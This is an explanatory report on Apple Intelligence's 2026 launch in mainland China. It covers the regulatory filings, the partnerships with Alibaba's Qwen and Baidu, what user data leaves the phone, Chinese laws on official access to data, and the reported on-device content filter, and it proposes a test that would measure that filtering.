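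Apple may be the first foreign company allowed by Beijing to use its own AI model in China, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in InternetUA's *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в iPhone* (2026). Apple reportedly trained that model with Alibaba's support, though. To use ChatGPT instead of Qwen, Apple or OpenAI would have had to get a model that OpenAI runs abroad through the same security assessment. There is no public sign that either company tried.

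### The approvals of July and October

According to 王智远, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) made Apple's filing, which is dated 8 July 2026. The regulator published it a week later in 网信中国's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice listing seven generative AI services that run on phones. The others came from Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the regulator had never cleared models made specifically for smartphones until then.

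A completed filing doesn't mean the features are open to users, as 网易数码 pointed out on the day of the notice. Some other coverage treated the filing as the last obstacle. Tolomia (2026), in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*, wrote that it resolved the regulatory problem with the rebuilt Siri, which was wrong, since Apple later left Siri AI out of the Chinese release.

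Apple also needed permission from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which issues the network access permits that phones need in China. In October the ministry added Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Alibaba's image generator, Tongyi Wanxiang, to the permits for the iPhone Duo, the iPhone 18 Pro and several earlier models, the South China Morning Post reported on 14 October. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026), which quotes an earlier article from the newspaper, notes that Alibaba owns it. There is little reason to doubt the October report, though, because it describes official permits and is consistent with Apple's own announcement two weeks later.

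王智远 guessed that Apple had spent the months after July on adaptation, testing and talks with regulators. The October permits support at least the part about regulators.

Regulators will probably stay involved after the release. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* says Apple needs the Chinese government's approval for ongoing updates to the models. The article doesn't specify which updates need approval. If even small ones do, Apple's models in China could often be a version behind those in other countries.

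### What two filing numbers show

Apple Intelligence and Alibaba's models have separate filing numbers, which shows that each company answers to the regulator for its own service. Apple completed a full filing, which is fairly good evidence that its service contains a model of its own. The Guangzhou guide suggests that a simpler registration would have been enough if Apple's service only passed requests to Qwen, which Alibaba had already filed.

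王智远 disagrees, writing that Apple's Shanghai company was formally the filer but Qwen was the model that passed the review. He gives no source and doesn't explain why Apple would file again for a model that already had a filing number. In *苹果“Apple智能”大模型完成国内备案 接入千问和AI能力*, 林 (2026) says Apple's company submitted the filing for an "Apple Intelligence" large model, which fits the type of filing better.

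The notice covers services that run on phones, so Apple's filing probably doesn't extend to models on its servers. Apple might need another filing to offer those in China. This would help explain why questions too hard for the phone go straight to Qwen, although Apple has not given this reason.

The numbers don't identify which model answers a particular request, because one filed service can contain several models, and a phone maker can put its own name on a service that uses someone else's technology. They also don't indicate where Apple's model came from, since Apple would have its own number whether it had trained the model from scratch or started from Qwen's parameters.

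### How the plan changed

Reports that Apple was looking for a Chinese partner date back to 2023, according to 王智远. By late 2024 it was reportedly working with Baidu. Firstpost reports that those talks failed because Baidu's models gave unsatisfactory answers and Baidu wanted more access to user data than Apple would allow, and that Apple then turned to other Chinese companies. Apple evaluated several models, including ones from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, according to a news report on techyes.

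Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the company's role on 13 February 2025 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He said that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and "in the end they chose to do business with us." As techyes pointed out, that left open whether Apple would add other Chinese partners. 王智远 also quotes him as calling Apple very selective. Tsai had an obvious interest in making Apple's choice sound like an honor, but he was speaking on the record about his own company's contract, so his statement is much better evidence than the accounts of the Baidu talks.

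Tsai didn't say what Alibaba would do. In June 2025, in one of the first detailed reports, 9to5Mac wrote that Apple and Alibaba were building an on-device system to analyse and modify Apple's models so that their output would meet the Chinese government's requirements. The Qwen that users see in the beta instead works alongside Apple's models and answers only when the user allows it. The companies may have changed the plan, or the 2025 reports may have described a second component that users don't see.

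The features then appeared by accident for some users in mainland China on 31 March 2026. City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026) reports that some users with an iPhone 15 Pro or later found a new "Apple Intelligence and Siri" entry in their settings. The entry soon disappeared, and people who had already downloaded the model lost access. Apple blamed a software fault and said that a launch would depend on regulatory approval. The Next Web pointed out that the incident exposed Apple to regulatory risk because the service had no filing yet.

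The version users saw that day differs from the current beta. In their screenshots, the assistant described itself as based on ERNIE, Baidu's family of models. That version also had an image playground feature, which Bloomberg later reported was missing from the Chinese release. Mark Gurman suspected a mistake partly because visual search seemed to use Google, whose services China blocks.

The ERNIE answer might mean that Apple was still testing Baidu's model a year after choosing Alibaba, but it is weak evidence because language models often misidentify themselves and anyone can edit a screenshot. The apparent use of Google is more informative, since Apple almost certainly didn't plan to launch with a service that is blocked in China. Apple was probably exposing unfinished software, so the incident is a poor guide to the final plan.

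Baidu was still a partner in July, when it and Alibaba both confirmed that they were working with Apple. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* noted that neither company explained how they would divide the work. 林 reports that the second beta of iOS 27 contained a component named SearchPartnerInferenceProvider, which would let Apple switch search and AI partners according to the rules in each region. The name refers to search, so the component is better evidence about Baidu's place in the system than about Qwen's. But it suggests that Apple was designing the system so that it could replace its partners.

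### Regulation, model size or control?

Each of the three usual explanations accounts for a different part of the arrangement.

Regulation explains why the outside chatbot is Qwen and why Apple needed years to introduce it, but not why Apple also uses its own model. Running everything on models that Alibaba had already filed with regulators would probably have been simpler under the Chinese rules. If China dropped those rules, Apple would probably bring in its own servers and ChatGPT, and Chinese users would still have two suppliers, Apple and OpenAI.

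The size limit explains why some requests have to leave the phone, but not why the larger model belongs to another company. Apple has its own large server models and still offers ChatGPT alongside them in other countries.

The size limit doesn't explain why any work stays on the phone, because cloud models have enough computing power for everything users need day to day, privacy aside, according to 中国电子报 (2026), a newspaper under China's industry ministry. It says manufacturers still invest in on-device AI partly to save money, which it considers an important reason. For example, if 10 million iPhones each summarised 50 notifications a day in the cloud, somebody would have to pay for a data centre to process 500 million requests daily, whereas on the phone those requests would run on a chip the owner has already bought. The newspaper also says the industry is moving from running everything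 possible on the device towards sharing work with the cloud, so Apple's division is fairly ordinary by Chinese standards.

The best explanation for Apple using its own model on the phone is that it wants to keep control. Samsung's phones face the same law and similar memory limits, but Samsung is taking small models from a Chinese startup, while Apple reportedly trained its own for China. With its own model, Apple can keep features alike across countries and change its chatbot partner without rebuilding summaries or photo editing. Apple's reported refusal to give Baidu more user data also supports this explanation, though that story comes from unnamed sources.

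Apple's desire for control also explains only part of the arrangement. Apple lets Alibaba's brand appear inside its own software, requires users to sign in before using Qwen, and reportedly accepts government approval of model updates. Outside China, it built Siri AI with Google's technology. Apple therefore doesn't insist on making every model itself. It seems to care more about deciding where another company's model appears and what data it receives.

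The most likely explanation combines the three. Apple keeps everyday work on its own model because of cost and control, but that model is limited, so Apple also needs a larger one. Regulation rules out ChatGPT and probably Apple's own servers, so Qwen handles some requests that Apple would handle itself in other countries. Apple has never published its reasons, so this explanation is based on how the product works and on comparisons with other countries and companies.

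### Objections in the United States

In May 2025, soon after the deal became public, American lawmakers warned that it might help China develop AI with the personal data of US citizens, according to 9to5Mac. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the deal "extremely disturbing" and said Apple could be enabling a company with close ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

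The worry about Americans' data applies to few people, because Apple's eligibility rules tie the Chinese version to mainland China. An American living in Shanghai could fall under those rules, but a user in Ohio with an American iPhone would not. If Alibaba keeps its promise not to train its models on users' requests, that reduces the risk further.

Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made an objection that doesn't depend on American data and is harder to answer: "we just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster." Even if Alibaba learns nothing from the requests, it gains a famous customer. 王智远, who welcomes the partnership, argues that this is its real value, because Alibaba's cloud business can now point to Apple when it approaches other large clients. It's unclear how much that matters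 to the AI race, since Alibaba already had 46.6% of the Chinese market for language models sold as a cloud service in the first half of 2026, according to figures he cites from the research company IDC.

The political pressure has since widened. In July, *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that two House committees had opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, which are often much cheaper. Their findings, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), appeared on 20 November, about two weeks after Apple's beta. *Senators warn Apple off Chinese memory chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators also urged Apple in July not to buy memory chips from the Chinese companies CXMT and YMTC.

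Apple doesn't appear to have answered Krishnamoorthi or Allen publicly. The closest Chinese response is about the delivery firm DoorDash, which the House committees had asked about its use of Chinese models. Experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the request politically driven and warned that such pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The cost argument hardly applies to Apple, which chose a Chinese model because it needed a partner that Chinese regulators would accept.

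In July members of Congress were also considering legislation to restrict American companies' reliance on Chinese AI, according to Tolomia. A law that banned Chinese models only inside the United States wouldn't affect the Qwen integration, but one that banned American companies from using them anywhere could end it. Apple could then switch off Qwen and keep the features that run on its own model, unless the law also covered a model that Alibaba had helped to train.

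## What data leaves the phone, and who may use it?

When Apple's model summarises a text or edits a photo on the phone, the content apparently stays there. A question to Qwen goes to Alibaba along with any attached picture or document. A picture that the user looks up with "Search" goes to Baidu or another app. Alibaba has promised not to train its models on what it receives through Apple's software. Neither Apple nor Alibaba appears to have promised that Alibaba won't store this data, and Chinese law requires Alibaba to help the police and state security agencies obtain data.

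| Task | What leaves the phone | Who receives it | Known terms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Clean Up and other work on the phone | Apparently no content, only anonymous statistics | Apple | Requests stay on the phone | Text in a beta of iOS 27 |
| A question to Qwen | The question and any attached picture or file | Alibaba | No training; storage period unknown | Company statements; testers' observations for the history |
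| Visual Intelligence "Search", default setting | The picture (inferred) | Baidu | No specific terms known | Testers' observations for the supplier |
| "Search" through another app | Possibly the picture (inferred) | The app's developer | Probably the app's own privacy policy (inferred) | Testers' observations for the supplier |

### Tasks that finish on the phone

According to TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026), text in the fifth beta of iOS 27 also indicates that Chinese iPhones process requests themselves and don't send them to Apple or to the local company that supplies a required security mechanism. The Chinese site IT Home reported the text in August.

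According to the same text, Apple collects some information anonymously and shares it in aggregate. An aggregate figure might be the number of phones that used summaries on a given day. TechNode doesn't specify what Apple collects or who gets the totals. The phone also downloads updates to the security mechanism, so whoever runs the download server can presumably see the phone's network address.

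This is fairly good evidence, because a false privacy notice would get Apple into legal trouble. But the text predates the Chinese beta by almost three months, and Apple may have changed it since. A tester could check by recording the phone's network traffic during a photo edit. Encryption would hide the content, but an upload the size of a photo would be easy to notice.

The result of a task may still leave the phone later. For example, if the user saves a summary in Notes and has iCloud switched on, a copy goes to Apple's storage service.

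### What Alibaba has promised about Qwen

According to Xinhua, users can choose whether to enable Qwen and what information to share, and Alibaba says it will not train on their requests or Qwen's responses. 王智远 found this promise in both companies' press releases and thinks they wrote it for regulators as well as users.

Apple's withdrawn Mac guide went slightly further. It said that Alibaba could not use the material to train *or improve* its models, according to Baptista. The October promise, as Xinhua reported it, doesn't clearly rule out improving the service without training a model. For example, Alibaba's staff could read failed answers and then rewrite Qwen's instructions.

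A promise not to train on users' data does not restrict storage or disclosure. Without breaking that promise, Alibaba could keep a question in the user's history for years, log the time and account of each request to detect abuse, or give a saved conversation to the police.

Alibaba almost certainly stores some conversations. DoNews' *苹果推送iOS 27.3开发者版，国行Siri接入通义千问* (2026) reports that questions and created content sync to the Qwen app in real time. DoNews labels the text as machine-generated, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it fits what 徐 and 爱范儿 reported about the shared history, so the sync is well supported for Qwen accounts. Providers normally keep an account's history on their servers, and a user could confirm this for Qwen by signing in on a second phone. It is less clear what the app shows people who use Sign in with Apple, but Alibaba could keep a copy of their conversations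 even if they see no history.

Neither company appears to have published how long Alibaba keeps requests from Apple users. Users should be able to find out when they sign in, because Article 17 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to disclose the storage period before they process personal data. Article 19 limits that period to the shortest time necessary for the purpose, but Alibaba could argue that it needs to keep conversations until the user deletes them, because the purpose of a chat history is to let users return to old conversations.

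When Apple announced its ChatGPT integration in 2024, it said that OpenAI would not store requests from people without an account and that their IP addresses would stay hidden. Apple has not publicised a similar no-storage promise for Qwen, which suggests that Alibaba hasn't made one.

The no-training promise may also stop applying when the user moves to the Qwen app. Alibaba made that promise for Apple's integration, and messages typed in the app presumably fall under the app's own terms. Neither company has explained which rules apply to earlier messages that carry over into the app.

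Qwen probably receives little personal information that the user didn't choose to send. Saleem (2026) guessed in *Apple Intelligence Turns To Alibaba's Qwen In China* that Apple would not give Qwen the access to users' apps that Siri AI has, and the first Chinese release doesn't include Siri AI anyway. Alibaba gets the question and any attachment, and probably also earlier messages from the same conversation and the user's login. It may also get a network address, which shows roughly where the phone is.

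### Pictures for Baidu and other apps

Alibaba's promise about training doesn't cover "Search" in Visual Intelligence, which uses Baidu or another app, such as the shopping app Dewu. Neither Apple nor Baidu appears to have published terms for these searches. It is unknown whether Baidu stores the pictures, trains on them or can connect them to a Baidu account.

According to Apple's developer documentation, an app such as Dewu can receive the selected part of the picture from the phone, along with some labels that describe it, and return matching items. The app could compare the picture with a small catalogue on the phone or upload it to the developer's server. For a shop with millions of products, uploading is much more likely. If the user is logged in, the developer can also add the search to that person's shopping history.

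A photo of a pair of trainers is usually harmless, but it may also show a child's face or the address on a parcel. Users can reduce this risk by moving closer to the object before they tap "Search".

### How Private Cloud Compute protects a request

Outside China, Private Cloud Compute offers much stronger protection than a promise not to train. Apple says that it processes a person's data there only to fulfil the request. In the design that Apple published in 2024, a request goes through these steps:

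1. The phone obtains an encryption key for each available server, together with a signed record of the software running on it.
2. The phone compares that record with a public log of Apple's software releases. If the software isn't in the log, the phone refuses to use the server.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can read it. A relay run by another company passes it on and hides the phone's network address from Apple.
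4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

The servers have no remote login that would let Apple's staff see a request while the model is processing it. They discard their storage keys whenever they restart, so any leftover data becomes unreadable.

Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check whether it secretly copies users' data or gives staff access. If Apple secretly installed different software, its record wouldn't match the public log and phones would refuse to connect. The protection still depends on Apple's chips and on the phone checking the record correctly, but users don't have to rely only on Apple's word. Alibaba has announced nothing comparable for Qwen.

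Apple logs limited technical information about requests, such as their approximate size. Users can create a report in the phone's settings that shows how Apple Intelligence processed their data.

### Does any Apple server model work in China?

The first release probably won't send requests to an Apple server. Text in the iOS 27 beta suggests that the phone processes requests itself and doesn't send them to Apple, and that text is better evidence than MacDailyNews's unsourced claim that requests go to local servers. The July approval also supports this reading, since it covered services that run on phones.

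数码探索家, a self-published technology account on Sina, wrote in August that Private Cloud Compute protects users of the Qwen integration. The claim probably repeats Apple's general description, which doesn't mention China. It is a little less clear whether the separate model that Apple reportedly trained for China uses Private Cloud Compute. MacRumors (2026) describes a "dual-track strategy" in which Apple offers its own model as well as Qwen, but that doesn't show that Apple's model runs on a server.

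A tester could look for more direct evidence by summarising a very long document on a Chinese iPhone and then checking the Apple Intelligence report in the settings. If the report listed a request to Private Cloud Compute, at least one Apple server model would be working in China.

The location where Alibaba processes requests is also unconfirmed. A post by the stock-market blogger 老铁说股 claims that complex tasks go to Alibaba Cloud servers in mainland China and that all the data stays there. The post gives no source and tells readers not to worry about privacy. The claim is plausible because Alibaba has large data centres in China and Chinese law restricts exports of personal data. If it is right, a Chinese iPhone used in Paris would send its Qwen requests to China.

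In *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, Lovejoy argues that protections like those of Private Cloud Compute are unlikely to apply in China, and considers the compulsory Qwen account a significant clue. The account lets Alibaba connect requests to a user, but it is weak evidence about Apple's own servers, since ChatGPT doesn't run on Private Cloud Compute in other countries either.

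### What Chinese law says about official access

Two laws require companies such as Alibaba to help the authorities. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law, in its original numbering, requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies protecting national security or investigating crimes. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when those agencies need data for the same purposes, and requires the agencies to follow "strict" approval procedures. Under Article 48 of the same law, a company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about 70,000 US dollars.

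Article 35 doesn't require the approval to come from a court. The fine for refusing a formal demand is small for Alibaba, but the company needs the state's permission to operate its services, so it would be very unlikely to refuse.

The Personal Information Protection Law places some limits on the authorities. Under Article 34, state bodies may process personal data only within their legal powers and only as far as their duties require. Under Article 35, they must notify the person unless the law requires secrecy or notification would interfere with their duties. A criminal or security investigation could easily meet one of those exceptions, so a user might never learn that the police had read a conversation.

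Article 11 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, under which both companies filed their services, also bars providers from illegally keeping or sharing questions that reveal who the user is. But Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal use of its service to keep records and report it to the authorities, so Alibaba may have to pass on information before any agency asks for it. In China, illegal use can include political speech that would be lawful in many other countries.

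Lovejoy suspects that China requires local models so that the government can monitor how people use them. These articles would let the authorities obtain particular conversations, and they apply to foreign companies in China too. But they don't order Alibaba to give the government a continuous copy of everything users ask. No public evidence shows that Alibaba does this, though such an arrangement would probably be secret.

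The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep certain network logs for at least six months. These logs record technical events such as connections, so the rule doesn't necessarily require Alibaba to keep the conversations themselves for that long.

Apple has faced a similar problem with iCloud. In 2018 it transferred the iCloud service for mainland Chinese accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the provincial government, and began keeping the encryption keys in China. Before then, Chinese authorities generally had to go through the American legal system to get iCloud content from Apple. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Stores iCloud Data on China's Government Servers*, Apple said it had argued against the requirement and lost, and that closing iCloud in China would have been worse for users' privacy.

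Wccftech's *Apple Stores iCloud Data On Government Servers In China* argues that the local keys theoretically give the government access to any of this data. IBTimes UK points out that no evidence has emerged that the government has used them. That is only mildly reassuring, since outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it had.

The iCloud case shows that Apple will accept Chinese control over where it keeps data rather than close a service. It may face the same choice with Siri AI, which uses Apple's server models. Apple could put Private Cloud Compute servers in China, but a system that can't reveal users' requests may be hard to reconcile with laws that require companies to help investigators.

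### One medical report, two routes

Suppose a woman in Hangzhou receives a three-page medical report as a PDF. It contains her name, her hospital number and a blood test showing an abnormal thyroid hormone level.

She first copies the text into Notes, selects it and asks Writing Tools for a summary. Apple's model summarizes it on the phone in a few sentences that mention the abnormal result, and Alibaba receives nothing. If iCloud syncs her notes, the report and the summary also go to the servers in Guizhou, as any other note would.

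The summary doesn't explain what might have caused the result, so she attaches the PDF to a question for Siri. Siri probably uses Qwen for questions about documents. If so, it asks for her permission before the phone sends the question and the file to Alibaba. She would probably get a more useful answer from Qwen, which has far more medical knowledge than Apple's small model. But Alibaba would then have a medical document with her name on it, and the conversation may remain in her Qwen history.

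Article 28 of the Personal Information Protection Law classifies health data as sensitive, and Article 29 requires companies that rely on consent to process such data to get separate consent for it. It isn't clear whether a general prompt about using Qwen is specific enough. Article 47 lets a user withdraw consent and ask Alibaba to delete the data, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

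极果 advises people to check the prompt before they give the system medical records, contracts or private chats. A woman who wants to understand a hormone result could also leave out the file with her test results and ask what usually causes a high or low level of that hormone. Alibaba could still connect the question to her login, but it wouldn't receive her hospital number or other results, and it couldn't tell whether she was asking about herself.

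## Does turning Qwen off remove content filtering?

Turning Qwen off probably doesn't remove content filtering. It keeps requests away from Alibaba's servers, but the filter reported for Chinese iPhones runs on the phone, where it would check the output of Apple's own models. The evidence for this filter is press reports from 2025 and text found in a beta of iOS 27. Nobody appears to have published a test of what it blocks.

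Chinese rules also make unfiltered Apple models unlikely. Apple made its own filing for a service that runs on phones, so it presumably has to meet the content rules even for users who never sign in to Qwen.

Filtering could happen in four places:

| Place | Method | Still active with Qwen off? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's model on the phone | Training that makes it avoid or reshape some answers | Yes, if it exists | Inference |
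| Separate software on the phone | A "security mechanism" from a local company | Probably | Beta text for the mechanism; press reports for the filtering |
| The Qwen model | Training | No, because the phone doesn't use Qwen | Press report that Qwen censors its output; inference for the method |
| Alibaba's servers | Checks on questions and answers | No | Inference from Chinese rules |

### The security mechanism in iOS 27

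A developer known as @aaronp613 found the text in the fifth beta of iOS 27, according to DoNews' *苹果为国行Apple Intelligence启动本地化部署* (2026), a machine-generated news item from 11 August. According to the text, requests stay on the phone, and the phone automatically downloads and updates a security mechanism from a local company.

DoNews describes the anonymous statistics that Apple collects as 依法上报 ("reported in accordance with the law"), which suggests that the law requires Apple to send the totals to the authorities. TechNode doesn't mention this, and a machine-generated summary is weak evidence for it. The totals could include how often the mechanism blocks something.

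If requests never leave the phone, any filter for them has to be on the phone too. Apple hasn't described how its filter works, but a typical design would handle a summary like this:

1. The user selects an article and asks for a summary.
2. The filter checks the article against a list of terms, or with a classifier, a small model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden.
3. If the article passes, Apple's model writes the summary.
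4. The filter checks the summary before the phone displays it.

Apple's tools for outside developers already check both the prompt and the answer for harmful content. A Chinese filter could use a similar structure with different rules.

We can only infer that the security mechanism filters content, since TechNode doesn't explain what it does. MacDailyNews calls it a content filter but gives no source. Journalists' descriptions of such a filter a year earlier are better evidence.

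### Alibaba's reported layer

In 2025 BGR wrote that the on-device models would remain Apple's and that Alibaba would add a layer on top to censor material the Chinese government objects to. This closely matches the beta text, in which Apple's model runs on the phone and a local company's component checks it.

9to5Mac added that, according to unnamed sources, the government would be able to go through Alibaba to request changes to the information users receive. Automatic updates would suit this arrangement, because a new rule could reach phones without a new version of iOS. But they are weak evidence that such requests happen, since any filter needs updates.

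9to5Mac wrote that the system would "analyze and modify" Apple's models, which may mean more than filtering. A filter blocks some of a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model, whereas modification changes the model's parameters. Apple may have done both. Alibaba reportedly helped with Apple's Chinese model, and 爱范儿 guessed that this help included safety alignment, which means training a model to avoid unwanted answers. If so, some of the filtering is in Apple's model and would remain even without the security mechanism.

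TechNode noted that the beta text doesn't identify the local company. Alibaba is the most likely candidate, since the 2025 reports said it would do this job. BGR also mentioned Baidu and Apple's Chinese iCloud partner, but in other roles. However, the reports are old and were wrong about the size of Baidu's role. If the company is Alibaba, a user who turns Qwen off would stop sending Alibaba questions but still have its software on the phone.

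### What the iOS 27.3 beta has shown

Published accounts of the iOS 27.3 beta don't settle whether the text is still there. PChome电脑之家's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026) covers the 7-gigabyte download but doesn't mention a security mechanism, and neither do the two hands-on tests by 爱范儿. MacDailyNews wrote in December that phones sold in mainland China download the mechanism, but it didn't name the company either and may have just repeated the August reports.

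The size of the download doesn't show whether it includes a content filter, because a list of terms and a small classifier could fit into 100 megabytes, less than 2% of the total.

The testers' requests were also unlikely to be blocked. They asked for a holiday plan, a politer message about a late proposal and an emoji of a panda in sunglasses. A filter aimed at political content would allow all of these, so the tests are not evidence that the filter is missing.

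Filtering is harder to notice in Siri because, with Qwen off, Siri may not answer a question about a political event, but it also doesn't answer harmless questions it can't handle. Summaries and rewriting are better places to look for filtering, because Apple's model normally does both without Qwen.

### What the Chinese standard requires

China's national standard on the security of generative AI services, in force since November 2025, grew out of a technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which lists 31 risks in five groups:

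- Content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power or damaging the country's image (8 risks)
- Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief or gender (9 risks)
- Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets (5 risks)
- Violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy (7 risks)
- Content too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine (2 risks)

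The provider has to prepare three sets of test questions, and testers draw a random sample from each:

| Test | Size of the set | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, covering the first two groups | 300 | At least 95% refused |
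| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Press coverage has mixed up these tests. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), the Chinese version must refuse at least 95% of 2,000 questions. But the Wall Street Journal passage it quotes gives 2,000 as the number of test questions and, separately, 95% as the refusal rate for prompts designed to trigger subversive or discriminatory answers. The two figures belong to different tests in the 2024 document. The Journal's article appeared after the national standard took effect, but its figures match the 2024 document, so the main thresholds probably haven't changed.

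With 300 questions in each sample, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first test and fail the second.

The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't avoid politics by blocking every political term. This gives it an incentive to train the model to give answers that officials will accept. Such filtering is harder to notice than a refusal, because the user gets a fluent answer and may not know what it leaves out.

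A Chinese iPhone that answers one forbidden question may still have a filter, since a service can pass the test while answering 5% of such questions.

According to the Journal, companies have to update the questions at least once a month, and specialised agencies help them prepare for the test. This may be one reason for the automatic updates on the phone, since a filter that changed only with iOS might lag behind the questions. Neither Apple nor the regulator has published the results of Apple's assessment, so it isn't known how much Apple's model refuses.

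### Training and filters in Qwen

With Qwen on, users probably meet at least two more kinds of filtering, one learned by the model and one added by Alibaba's service. 9to5Mac wrote in 2025 that Qwen3, then Alibaba's current generation of models, censors its output in line with Chinese government directives. It gave no refusal rate and didn't distinguish between the two kinds.

Some of the effect can come from training. Developers show the model examples of refusals and approved answers, or reward it for producing them, until the behaviour becomes part of its parameters. The choice of training text also matters. Under the 2024 document, a company may not collect text from a source if more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or harmful. A model trained this way may give thin answers about some events because its training text contained little about them, rather than because information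 is being withheld.

A hosted service can run separate programs on its servers that block questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. The company can also give the model hidden instructions about sensitive subjects. Alibaba can change these programs and instructions at any time without retraining the model.

In early 2025, the chatbot from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, sometimes began to answer a political question, then deleted the text and displayed a refusal. The deletion came from a check outside the model. But copies of the model that other people ran on their own computers also refused some questions or repeated official positions, so part of the censorship was in the model itself.

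Researchers can make the same comparison with Qwen, because Alibaba publishes many of its models. If a downloaded copy refuses a question, the cause is almost certainly training. If only the hosted service refuses, the likely cause is a filter or a hidden instruction, as long as both use the same version of the model.

Results from a downloaded Qwen model are only a rough guide to what iPhone users get. Alibaba hasn't disclosed which model answers iPhone users, and it may apply different checks to them than to users of its own app. No one appears to have published a measurement of filtering in the service Siri uses. A useful measurement would have to check the facts in each answer as well as count refusals, because a model that answered every question with the official position would otherwise look uncensored.

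The security mechanism might also check a question before the phone sends it to Qwen. In that case, a question sent through Siri would pass through more filters than the same question typed into the Qwen app. The reported beta text covers only requests that the phone processes itself, so this is speculation.

### Chinese iPhones abroad

Leaving China probably doesn't remove the filter either. iPhones bought in China keep the Chinese version, as Dobler (2026) also reports in *Apple Intelligence in China*.

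MacDailyNews is the only source for the claim that the filter stays active abroad. It ties both the filter and the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence to model numbers ending in CH/A, Apple's code for mainland China. The claim is plausible, because Apple would have to build a separate unfiltered mode for travellers to turn the filter off abroad, and nobody has reported one.

So a student who buys an iPhone in Chengdu and moves to Toronto would probably still have the filter on the phone. If she uses Qwen there, her questions also go to a service that Alibaba runs under Chinese rules.

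Some phones bought outside China get the Chinese version because of their location and their owner's Apple Account. Nobody has reported whether these phones also download the mechanism, or whether they keep it after leaving the country.

### A test that would settle the question

A tester would need one iPhone sold in mainland China and one sold abroad, preferably the same model with the same iOS version and language settings. The tester would run every task twice on the Chinese phone, once with Qwen on and once with it off, and run the same tasks on the foreign phone with ChatGPT off.

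The tasks should be ones that Apple's model can do alone. For example, the tester could ask Writing Tools to summarise 50 short passages on politically sensitive subjects and 50 neutral passages of similar length and difficulty. Because a model can word its answer differently each time, each phone should summarise every passage at least three times, giving at least 900 summaries across the three set-ups.

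Someone who doesn't know which phone wrote each summary should then check whether it leaves out or changes an important fact. The tester should count refusals separately and check the Apple Intelligence report in the foreign phone's settings to confirm that the phone didn't send the passages to Apple's larger server models.

Suppose the Chinese phone with Qwen off refuses 20 of the 50 sensitive passages and one neutral passage, while the foreign phone refuses one of each. That would be strong evidence that the Chinese phone filters content independently of Qwen. If the Chinese phone instead refused sensitive passages only with Qwen on, turning Qwen off would remove the filtering, at least for summaries.

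A difference between the phones wouldn't by itself show the cause, because Apple reportedly trained a separate model for China. Identical refusal messages for very different passages would suggest a separate filter, while summaries that omit the same facts without notice would suggest training.

Siri should be tested separately with Qwen on, because it does not answer harder questions without Qwen. The tester should also record the date of each run and repeat the whole comparison a few weeks later, because an automatic update could change the results without any visible change to iOS.
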